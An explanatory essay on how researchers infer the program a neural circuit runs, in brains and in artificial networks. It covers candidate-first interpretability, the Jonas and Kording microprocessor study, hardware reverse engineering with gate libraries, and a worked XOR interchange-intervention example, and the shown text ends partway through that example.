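# Working out what program a neural circuit runs, and why it helps to have candidate programs first

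## The problem and the two ways of searching for a program

A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together produce a behaviour. Artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI, also have circuits, which are parts of the network that suffice for one behaviour. Neuroscientists study circuits in animals, and mechanistic interpretability researchers study them in artificial networks. Both groups want to know what program a circuit runs, meaning which intermediate quantities it computes between input and output, and by what steps.

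The data on some circuits are nearly complete. Neuroscientists have made wiring maps, called connectomes, of the whole nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the brain of an adult fruit fly. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read the strength of every connection and record every unit while the network runs. But neither kind of data includes a description of the program, and researchers disagree about how best to look for one.

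Sorting cards shows how a program differs from both the function and the wiring. Ruth and Tom each have a shuffled pack of 52 and want to sort it by suit, and by rank within each suit. Ruth picks up one card at a time and slides it into place among the cards already in her hand, comparing it with its neighbours. Tom deals the pack into thirteen piles by rank, stacks the piles in order, deals again into four piles by suit, and stacks those. Both methods put every pack in the same order, so Ruth and Tom compute the same function, but they run different programs. Ruth makes about 700 comparisons on a typical pack, while Tom makes 104 placements and never compares one card with another.

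An observer who sees only the packs before and after cannot tell which method produced which, but one who interrupts halfway can, because Ruth will be holding a run of ordered cards and Tom will have thirteen piles. Timing them also gives a hint, since Ruth finishes early if the pack is nearly in order to begin with, while Tom takes the same time whatever the pack. The program is also distinct from the wiring that carries it out, which here is the nerves and muscles of their hands. Ruth's hands could have carried out Tom's program, and so could a machine with no hands.

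Neuroscientists usually draw these distinctions using three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains the levels as questions a researcher asks. At the computational level, the researcher asks what the system does and why, and answers with a mathematical function and a reason it suits the environment. At the algorithmic level, the researcher asks how the system does it, and at the implementational level, where in the brain each step takes place. Marr thought a complete understanding needed all three levels, but he advised starting with the computational one because an algorithm is easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the hardware it runs on.

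### Circuit-first and candidate-first search

Interpretability researchers have two strategies, only one of which follows Marr's advice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) named them "where-then-what" and "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In a circuit-first search (where-then-what), researchers disable or overwrite components of the network, keep the ones whose loss degrades the output, and check that these components alone reproduce the whole network's answers. They then try to work out what each one does, for instance by looking for the inputs that activate it most.

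In a candidate-first (what-then-where) search, researchers write down a program, then look for its intermediate quantities in the network's activity. They use an alignment map, which is a rule for translating patterns of activity into values of the program's variables. The standard test is the interchange intervention. For example, a network might compute the price of an order from the number of items, the unit price and the delivery charge. One candidate program multiplies the number of items by the unit price to get a subtotal, then adds delivery. Another starts with the delivery charge and adds the unit price once for each item. Both give 11 for three items at 2 with delivery at 5, and 41 for four items at 10 with delivery at 1.

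The experimenter now runs the network on the small order, but overwrites the units that supposedly hold the subtotal with the values they took on the large order. If those units hold a subtotal, the network should output 45, which is 40 for the goods plus the small order's delivery charge of 5. If they hold the rival program's running total, which already includes delivery, it should output 41. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, on which the network and the candidate program give the same output.

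Circuit-first search doesn't require anyone to guess the answer in advance, which is an advantage because networks often solve problems in ways people would not think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise elephants by the texture of the hide rather than the outline, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a method unlikely to appear on a list of candidate programs.

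A circuit-first search can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Something similar happens in language models. When researchers remove attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on other words, later components partly compensate. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a part is supposed to perform, then choose an intervention whose outcome would differ between rival accounts. Following this advice requires candidate programs, even in a circuit-first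 search.

They cite an experiment on mice that worked this way. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a frontal area of cortex keep up activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity by itself, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half and found that its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. It seems that either half can hold the plan alone, and that an undisturbed half can restore the other through the link between them. This answer combines possibilities from the original list, but the experimenters knew from the list which two perturbations to compare.

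### Proposing and testing

Under either strategy, somebody has to propose a program and somebody has to test it, and researchers disagree about which is harder. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who also challenged his colleagues to recover programs from small networks, argued in 2023 that proposing is harder and that testing might not be very difficult. Proposing a program from the network's behaviour resembles program synthesis, in which a machine writes a program from a specification or from examples of inputs and outputs. Proposing one from the network's structure is more like translating between programming languages. Computer scientists had found both problems hard. At the time, they could only partly automate translation even between Python and Java, which, unlike a network's weights, were designed to be readable. Casper added that the published successes involved tasks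 so simple that a person could write the program by hand, so researchers had scarcely had to face the hard step.

One published reply granted that this was possible but called it "far from obvious". It also defended toy problems, arguing that solving them has often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper answered that toy problems are a more tractable kind of problem, and that writing simple algorithms by hand would not count as a research programme in program synthesis.

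Language models have since made it cheap to propose programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a Python program for each of 1,664 attention heads in four other models, for about $150 in total. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But in one of the models, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so the early replacements are weak evidence that the programs were right.

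A side result is stronger evidence that having candidates helps. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, an early language model, the best-fitting program was one that the program-writing model had written for a different head. This suggests that choosing from a shared set of programs worked better than closely examining the head in question, though picking the best of many programs will also produce some good fits by luck.

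Khan, Kohli and colleagues studied both jobs together in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They gave AI agents 84 small circuits with known programs and asked for an explanation of each part. On a hand-checked sample, the three strongest models scored 1.94 out of 2 for how well their hypotheses followed from their observations. Their plans for testing those hypotheses scored between 1.24 and 1.71, and only 52% of the code runs by GPT-5.4, the best planner, worked. Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable testing is now the main obstacle, which is the opposite of Casper's view. However, their circuits had about two parts each, and a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. The best agent's descriptions of the parts scored 0.59 out of 1. Proposing a sensible hypothesis no longer looks like the hard step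 for simple programs, but Casper may still be right about large and unfamiliar ones.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as discovery. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that roughly matched human explanations on six published circuit analyses. Its language model showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one, and could infer others from superficial cues. Such an agent starts with candidates from the literature, including the doubtful ones. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the head attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of them.

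Translation has also advanced. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that, under one simplifying condition, such a network has an exact equivalent in a programming language whose operations mirror its own. This exact program is too long to be useful to a reader, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. So they pruned the steps that had no effect on the answers and tried to replace the rest with entries from a library of known simple operations. This often produced a short, readable program when the network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, but failed when it could not. The candidates here are individual operations, and without them even an exact translation may tell a reader very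 little.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an easier case. An AI agent read the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout and translated the network into Python without running it. The translation matched the network in every game state. But another AI model had written that network directly and set only 4% of its weights, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them.

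Neuroscience has a similar argument for having candidate programs first. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes (2020) expects progress towards AGI, or human-level artificial intelligence, from researchers who already know in general what useful algorithms might look like, who also know neuroscience and psychology, and who look for ways all of this might fit together without trying to explain every spike of every neuron. Byrnes's intuition is that evolution may have built a function in some bizarre way, but if the function is useful, the useful part must have a legible account in terms of what the animal needs. Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, which learns. For the brainstem and hypothalamus, which house many instincts, Byrnes allows that an instinct might help in hundreds of situations and hurt in hundreds of others,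 with no simple explanation.

### What a list is worth

A circuit with ten inputs and one output, each either on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible input combinations. A function assigns "on" or "off" to each combination, so there are 2^1024 possible functions, a number with 309 digits. If an experimenter assumes nothing about the function, each combination tested rules out half of the functions that remain. After 1,000 combinations, more than 16 million functions still fit, one for each way of assigning outputs to the 24 untested combinations. Even testing all 1,024 would identify only the function, and many programs compute the same function.

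Suppose there are eight equally likely candidate programs, one of which is right. Three yes/no tests can find it, reducing the candidates to four, then two, then one, provided that the tests never err and always split the remaining candidates evenly. If all eight compute the same function, their outputs will match on every input, so the experimenter has to look inside the circuit, as with the swapped subtotal.

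Real tests are noisy, and Bayes' rule gives the weight that each result deserves. For candidates A and B and a result E, its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

The odds of A over B after a result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under A to its probability under B. If the result had a 90% probability under A and 10% under B, even odds become 9 to 1, and a second independent result with the same probabilities makes them 81 to 1. If it had a 90% probability under both, the odds don't change, so A's good fit is no reason to prefer it to B.

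The formula compares only A and B. Suppose A gave the observed result a probability of one in a hundred and B gave it one in ten thousand. The odds shift by a factor of 100 in favour of A, even though A predicted the result very badly. If the true program is not among the candidates, the tests can only pick the best of the wrong ones, and more tests will often make that choice look more certain. Researchers can partly guard against this by checking how well the winner fits in absolute terms. This check is also limited, because Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations with perfect scores in networks small enough for an exhaustive count.

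A sensible list of candidates can omit the answer, as the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during suckling show. Byrnes describes the case in a later essay on simulating brains, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), drawing on a book by the physiologist Gareth Leng. Every few minutes these neurons fire in synchronised bursts, and each burst releases a pulse of hormone that makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew exactly what they had to explain, and the natural candidates for the synchronising link were synapses and direct electrical junctions. But the cells had neither between them, and an explanation took another twenty years. In a computer model from 2008, the cells release chemical signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. A list limited to conventional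 wiring would not have included this mechanism.

### Where candidates come from

Much therefore depends on how researchers choose the programs on the list. One source of candidates is analysis of the task. Zednik describes a "mirroring" heuristic, which means assuming that the brain's steps have the same structure as the mathematics that describes the behaviour. For example, people often combine evidence with prior expectations roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and some neuroscientists have inferred from this that neurons represent probabilities and apply the rule. Zednik warns that many algorithms approximate the same function, and that the general algorithm for exact Bayesian inference needs an impractical amount of computation, so a brain may be unable to run the program that mirrors the mathematics.

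Researchers can take existing algorithms from engineering as candidates and use behaviour to choose among them. Sanborn and colleagues (2010), who studied how people sort things into categories, compared three algorithms from machine learning. Human judgements depend on the order in which examples arrive. Only particle filtering, which keeps a set of running guesses and updates them with each new example, showed the same kind of dependence. This is good evidence against the other two algorithms, but weaker evidence for particle filtering, because it was compared with only those two.

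Hardware limits also shorten the list of candidate programs. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) separate details that constrain the choice of algorithm, such as a computer's finite memory, from details that only serve whatever algorithm is running, such as the chemical treatment of the silicon. They think surprisingly few details of the brain constrain the algorithm. Two of the most important are that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing and connections use energy. If two neurons have to carry two independent quantities under these limits, then for suitable inputs the arrangement that uses the least energy gives one quantity to each neuron instead of mixing them. A recording from a single neuron then reveals something about the program.

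Whittington and Dorrell also discuss a small artificial network that sorts the four corners of a square into two classes, with opposite corners in the same class. A third coordinate puts a gap between the classes. When the gap is wide, the trained network uses two internal units to read that coordinate directly, but when the gap is narrow, it gives each point its own unit. They show that the difference in energy use is enough to produce the switch, so knowing how much energy each program uses helps a researcher predict which one to expect. They call their general thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their argument concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they concede that researchers studying vision often do not know the algorithm or even the task.

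### What researchers can measure in an artificial network

Testing a candidate is far easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Chris Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, notes that an interpretability researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return later to the same unchanged units. A neuroscientist records some neurons for a limited time, and every animal has a different brain. A connectome generally leaves out the strengths of the connections, while an artificial network's file contains their exact values. Some networks also reuse the same weights across the whole image, so they have fewer distinct units. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early visual layers of one well-known image network, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

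The gap is widest for interventions. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on or off with light, but an interchange intervention requires copying the exact activity from one run into another run that is otherwise identical. No experimenter can fully do this in a living animal.

Brains also keep information in places that a wiring map does not show. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food later. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes describes a likely mechanism: two molecular changes that begin in certain cortical neurons 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who measured those neurons but assumed that only the last few seconds mattered might be unable to make sense of the data. Gene expression, slow-acting receptors and non-neuronal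 cells called glia raise similar problems. An artificial network has no counterpart to these, and its file contains everything that affects the output.

Even with complete access to a network, researchers still have to come up with candidate programs. Olah remarks that nobody knows the range of functions a unit is likely to perform, so researchers can't just write down a couple of hypotheses and design an experiment to distinguish them. Feature visualisation partly solves this problem. A computer starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the unit responds strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, and not only an eye, the unit probably detects dogs' heads. This gives researchers ideas about what single units do, but they still have to work out the steps that join them.

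## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

If researchers don't know what program a circuit runs, they can't easily tell whether their methods would find it. One solution is to try the methods on a machine that engineers already understand. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed a thought experiment of this kind in 2002, asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the argument. An engineer traces the radio's components and draws a circuit diagram that someone else could use to build another. Lazebnik's biologists remove a transistor from each of a hundred radios, report that the damaged radios buzz, and draw a diagram of boxes and arrows that doesn't contain enough information to build a radio.

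Brown then imagines a group of neuroscientists who come across a computer. One puts electrodes on the circuit board and finds more activity around the processor during heavy computation. Others photograph the heat from the computer's parts and discover that opening a file involves a network of processor, memory and disk. Another lowers a fine electrode into the arithmetic circuitry, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and declares it a number area. A colleague collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and shows that the display doesn't work without the video card. Some of these findings are useful, and the heat camera can diagnose a broken disk controller, but none explains how the computer works. Brown concludes that experiments should test specific proposals about mechanisms.

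### The chip and the games

Brown made up the results in the parable, but Jonas and Kording (2017) did the experiments in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring. Their map of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, is accurate enough to run the original games in simulation, and researchers can read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

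Jonas and Kording used the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic logic unit adds and subtracts them. This unit contains an adder made of logic gates, each of which consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this description.

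### What each method found

Jonas and Kording started with the wiring, using an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by what they connected to and how far away. The types made some sense. One contained transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock, two consisted mostly of inverters (which turn on into off and off into on), and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect each transistor's position in the circuit. Jonas and Kording could say what each type did because they already knew the chip. They knew of no algorithm that could recover much more than such types from wiring alone.

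Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists do with lesions. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Of the other 385, damaging about 200 stopped two games and damaging about 186 stopped just one. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because damaging it stopped only that game. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games. The test was also crude, because it could not detect failures after the first frame.

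Neuroscientists often measure a cell's tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they display was directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's activity vary between stages of the game.

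The researchers then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a calculation that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong group correlations in real neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how the cells interact. It also appeared in this chip, whose parts interact in very simple ways, so finding it is little help in working out what a circuit computes.

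Averaging the activity within regions of the chip, much as a brain scan does, produced signals that looked rather like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms. The signals' power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system has organised itself near a critical point between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording found that idea very hard to apply to a processor. The rhythms were by-products of the computation, and their frequencies were of little use for working out how information flowed.

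To trace influences between regions, they used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another, Y. The method compares two models:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₂₀X(t−20) + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past activity to a model that predicts Y from its own past clearly reduces the model's error. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told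 the true influences from the false ones.

Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors together, using a method that describes each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns over time. They used six patterns, because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared each with 25 signals that engineers have named. Two of the patterns tracked the two phases of the chip's clock, and another tracked the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

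This was the most successful analysis, and the only one that used a list of possible answers. However, the list contained signals, not the steps of a program. Someone could know that a chip has a clock and sometimes writes to memory without knowing how it adds two numbers.

### What an engineer would look for

An engineer would expect a processor to contain an adder, and would know roughly what one looks like. Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, and an adder works from right to left, as people do on paper. In each column it adds two digits, A and B, and the carry from the previous column, C. It produces one digit of the answer and a carry for the next column. A truth table lists all eight cases:

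| A | B | C | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so two XOR gates can compute the sum:

Sum = (A XOR B) XOR C

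The carry is 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1:

Carry out = (A AND B) OR (B AND C) OR (C AND A)

A designer can save a gate by reusing A XOR B, because (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B)) gives the same carry in all eight cases. The one-bit adder then needs five gates. To add longer numbers, the designer puts several of these adders in a row and connects each carry output to the next adder's carry input. For example, 3 + 1 is 011 + 001 in binary. The right and middle columns each give 0 and carry 1, and the left column gives 1, so the answer is 100, which is 4.

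Suppose an engineer has a chip's wiring diagram with no labels. The engineer can pick a wire, find three earlier wires that determine its value, and work out its value in all eight cases. If the results match the last column of the table, the wire may be a carry. One match is weak evidence, because there are only 256 possible functions of three on/off inputs and a chip has thousands of wires. A circuit that takes a majority vote of three inputs would match too. But if other gates compute the sum from the same three wires, and the carry feeds into an identical group of gates, forming a chain of eight groups, the engineer has almost certainly found an adder for eight-digit binary numbers.

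The adder also shows how a lesion could stop one game and not another. If damage left the carry from the right-hand column permanently on, the chip would still add 3 and 5 correctly, because that column should carry 1 anyway, but it would calculate 2 + 2 as 6. A game that added only pairs of odd numbers while starting up would run normally, but another might crash, even though the damaged part has no special connection with either game.

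Jonas and Kording write that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them, and that the right structure, once hypothesised, would be "reasonably easy to test". *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations. Casper similarly holds that proposing a program is harder than testing it. But Jonas and Kording caution that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous, and that if the brain isn't simple, repeated guessing and testing might never arrive at the right one.

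### Searching a chip with a library

Some engineers reverse-engineer chips to find malicious circuitry or stolen designs. They often begin with a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections that doesn't show which gates belong together. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (2013), Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues automated much of the work by searching netlists for known parts.

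Their software first looks for small pieces of the circuit. For each gate, it finds every set of up to six earlier signals that completely determines the gate's output. There are usually 15 to 35 such sets. It works out the gate's output as a function of each set and compares that function with a library that includes the adder's carry. The comparison doesn't depend on the order of the inputs or the arrangement of the gates, so the software can recognise a carry circuit whichever formula the designer used.

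It then looks for connections between pieces that suggest what they do together. If each piece passes its carry to the next, they probably form an adder. If several pieces share a control signal, they may form a multiplexer, which chooses between inputs. In a chip design for arithmetic with decimals, this step found 37 adders and subtractors and 140 multiplexers.

The software identifies other parts by guessing what they are and then proving it. In a binary counter, each digit changes only when all the lower digits are 1, so the connections form a distinctive pattern in which each digit depends on all the lower ones. The software finds groups of storage elements with this pattern, then uses a logic solver to check that they would count. For larger parts, it checks whether some setting of the control wires would make the unknown circuit match a reference part on every possible input. This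 is a much stronger test than a correlation, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

On eight test designs, the software assigned between 45% and 93% of the gates to known kinds of part, with the highest figure for a small processor. The gates it missed were largely irregular control logic, which has few repeated patterns to match. Subramanyan and colleagues also tried the software on a much larger chip with about 375,000 logic elements. After they removed redundant elements, the software identified 68% of the remaining gates in a little over two hours.

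Some of its successes depended on knowing more about the particular chip. Arithmetic units differ in which operations they perform, so a general library can't easily include them. To find the arithmetic unit in a version of the 8051, another 8-bit processor, Subramanyan and colleagues identified its operations from the processor's instruction set and looked for a part that could perform them. They knew from the large chip's data sheet that it contained a display controller, so they wrote a special search and found more than 12,000 gates that read image data.

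But a library can also help engineers find something that isn't in it. Subramanyan and colleagues hid a kill switch in the 8051 that permanently set the arithmetic unit's output to zero after five XOR instructions in a row. The library had no entry for kill switches, but the software found an extra counter and a part that could block the arithmetic unit's output. They argue that an analyst could have worked out the rest from these clues. This is plausible, but they already knew what they had hidden and didn't test the claim on an analyst who didn't know.

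Later engineers have used the same approach. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes searching for chains of carry gates, then checking each candidate against formulas such as A ± B. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) lists custom searches based on hypotheses about the target structures among the methods suited to an analyst's first phase of work.

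An engineer who has found a chip's parts still has to work out what the whole chip does with them. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. They found many formal methods for confirming a hypothesis about what a part does, but far fewer for combining the parts into an algorithm. One project did produce a Python program that reproduced a circuit's behaviour. The only method proposed for the last step, working out what the algorithm is for, is manual analysis by experts. The published results may also be less reliable than they look, because only 30 of the papers' tools and datasets were public, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results with only seven.

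Jonas and Kording had much the same kind of data about the 6502 as these engineers have about their chips, although they would first have had to group the transistors into gates. The engineers got further because they had a library and could calculate exactly what each gate does. Neuroscientists would need substitutes for both. *Where are the cores in this thing?* (2022) lists some operations that researchers can already recognise in neural circuits, such as weighted sums and competitions in which the most active cell silences the others. According to the paper, researchers cannot yet analyse most neural circuits the way engineers analyse electronic ones.

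### Objections to the experiment

Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naïve, and a good neuroscientist would not conclude much from a single set of lesions. They reply that these are standard techniques taught to graduate students, and that anyone with a better method can try it on the chip, where the answer is known. Interpretability researchers have since built artificial networks with known answers so that they can test their methods too. I think Jonas and Kording's reply only partly succeeds, because the study never tested what an experimenter could learn by using each result to choose the next experiment.

 

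Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes how such an experimenter might succeed. They could set the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it works, do the same with small groups to discover the logic gates, and then move on to a circuit the size of an adder. Combined with the wiring map, these findings might give a description that would satisfy an engineer. Benster doubts that the same approach would work in a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules at all. Even on the chip, the experimenter would have to decide which transistors to test together, which is much easier for someone who expects to find gates and adders.

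Another objection is that starting a video game is an uninformative behaviour, because it uses so many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely accept this, and say the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had just repeated one arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that uses only one of a brain's abilities. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue that studying or disturbing parts of the brain is not enough without careful work on behaviour. Better behaviours would have improved the experiment, but choosing them also depends on having candidates, because a researcher would have to suspect that the chip can add before thinking to make it do only addition.

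Most of the differences between a processor and a brain should make the processor easier to understand. The chip is small and deterministic, it has one type of component, and experimenters can do anything they like to it. Brains are noisy, slow and massively parallel, they evolved without a designer, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. These differences are the most obvious objection to comparing the two. Jonas and Kording agree that they are a reason for caution, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

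Benster points out that damaging neurons may be more informative than damaging transistors, because it often changes behaviour slightly, whereas damaging a transistor usually either crashes the game or does nothing. For example, Vladimirov and colleagues (2018) used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Destroying cells in an area that researchers thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often. That is a more specific clue than a crash, but it still doesn't identify the program the circuit runs.

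The difference between brains and chips is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the engineers' library. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (2023) warns that many of neuroscientists' concepts come from other fields and were not made for brains. A search for adders works on a chip because its designers used adders. In a brain, the same search might find nothing, or something that only resembles an adder.

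### Measuring every neuron in a worm

Kording later joined a proposal to collect much better data from a real animal. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) suggest measuring how the output of every neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* depends on its inputs. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had most of its wiring diagram since 1986. But the diagram alone predicts the neurons' activity poorly.

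The plan is to breed worms in which a few random neurons respond to light. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive, so a typical worm would have about two such neurons. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope, flash a light, and record how all the other neurons responded. Colour markers would identify each neuron, so researchers could combine results from different worms. Testing all of the roughly 90,000 possible pairs of neurons is feasible.

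Haspel and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that they would need about 900,000 seconds of recordings, such as ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. They give this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours. Handling the worms would take much longer than recording them. They estimate that one set of equipment could process 50,000 worms a year, so the experiment would take nearly two years, or less with several sets.

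They would then fit a model to each neuron and connect the models to one another and to a simulated body. The simulation should crawl, feed, lay eggs and respond to an experimenter stimulating a neuron as a real worm does. It would leave out learning, which takes longer than the recordings can cover. Stimulating the neurons is essential to the plan. An earlier project, OpenWorm, tried to build a simulation from published data, but many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, so researchers can't infer those properties from behaviour.

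The 6502 study suggests that a working simulation of the worm would not by itself reveal the worm's program. Jonas and Kording had a simulation that was good enough to run the games, and they still had to find out what the parts were doing. The worm simulation might be even harder to interpret, because Haspel and colleagues suggest starting with a transformer for each of the 302 neurons, and those networks would need explaining too. They recognise the problem, calling prediction "only the first step" and describing the "holy grail" as linking the activity of neurons to functions that people can interpret.

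Two other papers make the same distinction. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* notes that simulating a circuit can show what it computes without explaining how its components work together. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that a reverse-engineered description should preserve a circuit's program as well as its function.

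A good simulation would, however, make candidate programs much easier to test. Researchers could carry out interchange interventions on it, which they can't fully do in a living worm. They would still need to check the most important results in real worms, because a simulation that matches the animal under ordinary conditions may not match it under the artificial conditions these interventions create.

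## A network that computes XOR, with every explanation counted

If an artificial network is small enough, researchers can list every possible explanation of it and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues did this with networks that compute XOR, the function from the adder that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They had complete data and searched exhaustively, so if several explanations pass, the tests are not strict enough to narrow them down to one.

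XOR has many possible programs. One of them is:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

This program works out whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and gives 1 if at least one is on but not both. Call it the either-but-not-both program. Another is the two-case program:

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two-case program computes whether a is on alone and whether b is on alone, and outputs 1 if either is true. It gives the same output as the either-but-not-both program for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are on, the either-but-not-both program has two 1s before its last step, while the two-case program has two 0s.

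### An interchange intervention worked by hand

Take a made-up network with five internal units, each either on (1) or off (0). Each unit adds up its inputs, some with a minus sign, and turns on if the total passes a threshold. For example, r turns on when a − b is more than 0.5. In logical terms, the units compute:

r = a AND NOT b

s = b AND NOT a

t = a AND b

p = r OR s OR t

q = t AND NOT (r OR s)

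output = p AND NOT q

| a | b | r | s | t | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On every input, p equals a OR b, and q equals a AND b. So an experimenter might guess that the network runs the either-but-not-both program and stores the program's two intermediate values in p and q.

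To test this, the experimenter runs the network with both inputs on, which normally gives 0, but overwrites q with the value it takes when only a is on. This changes q from 1 to 0 and leaves p at 1, so the output becomes 1. The program also gives 1 under the same change, because its value for a OR b is still 1, its value for a AND b is now 0, and 1 AND NOT 0 is 1.

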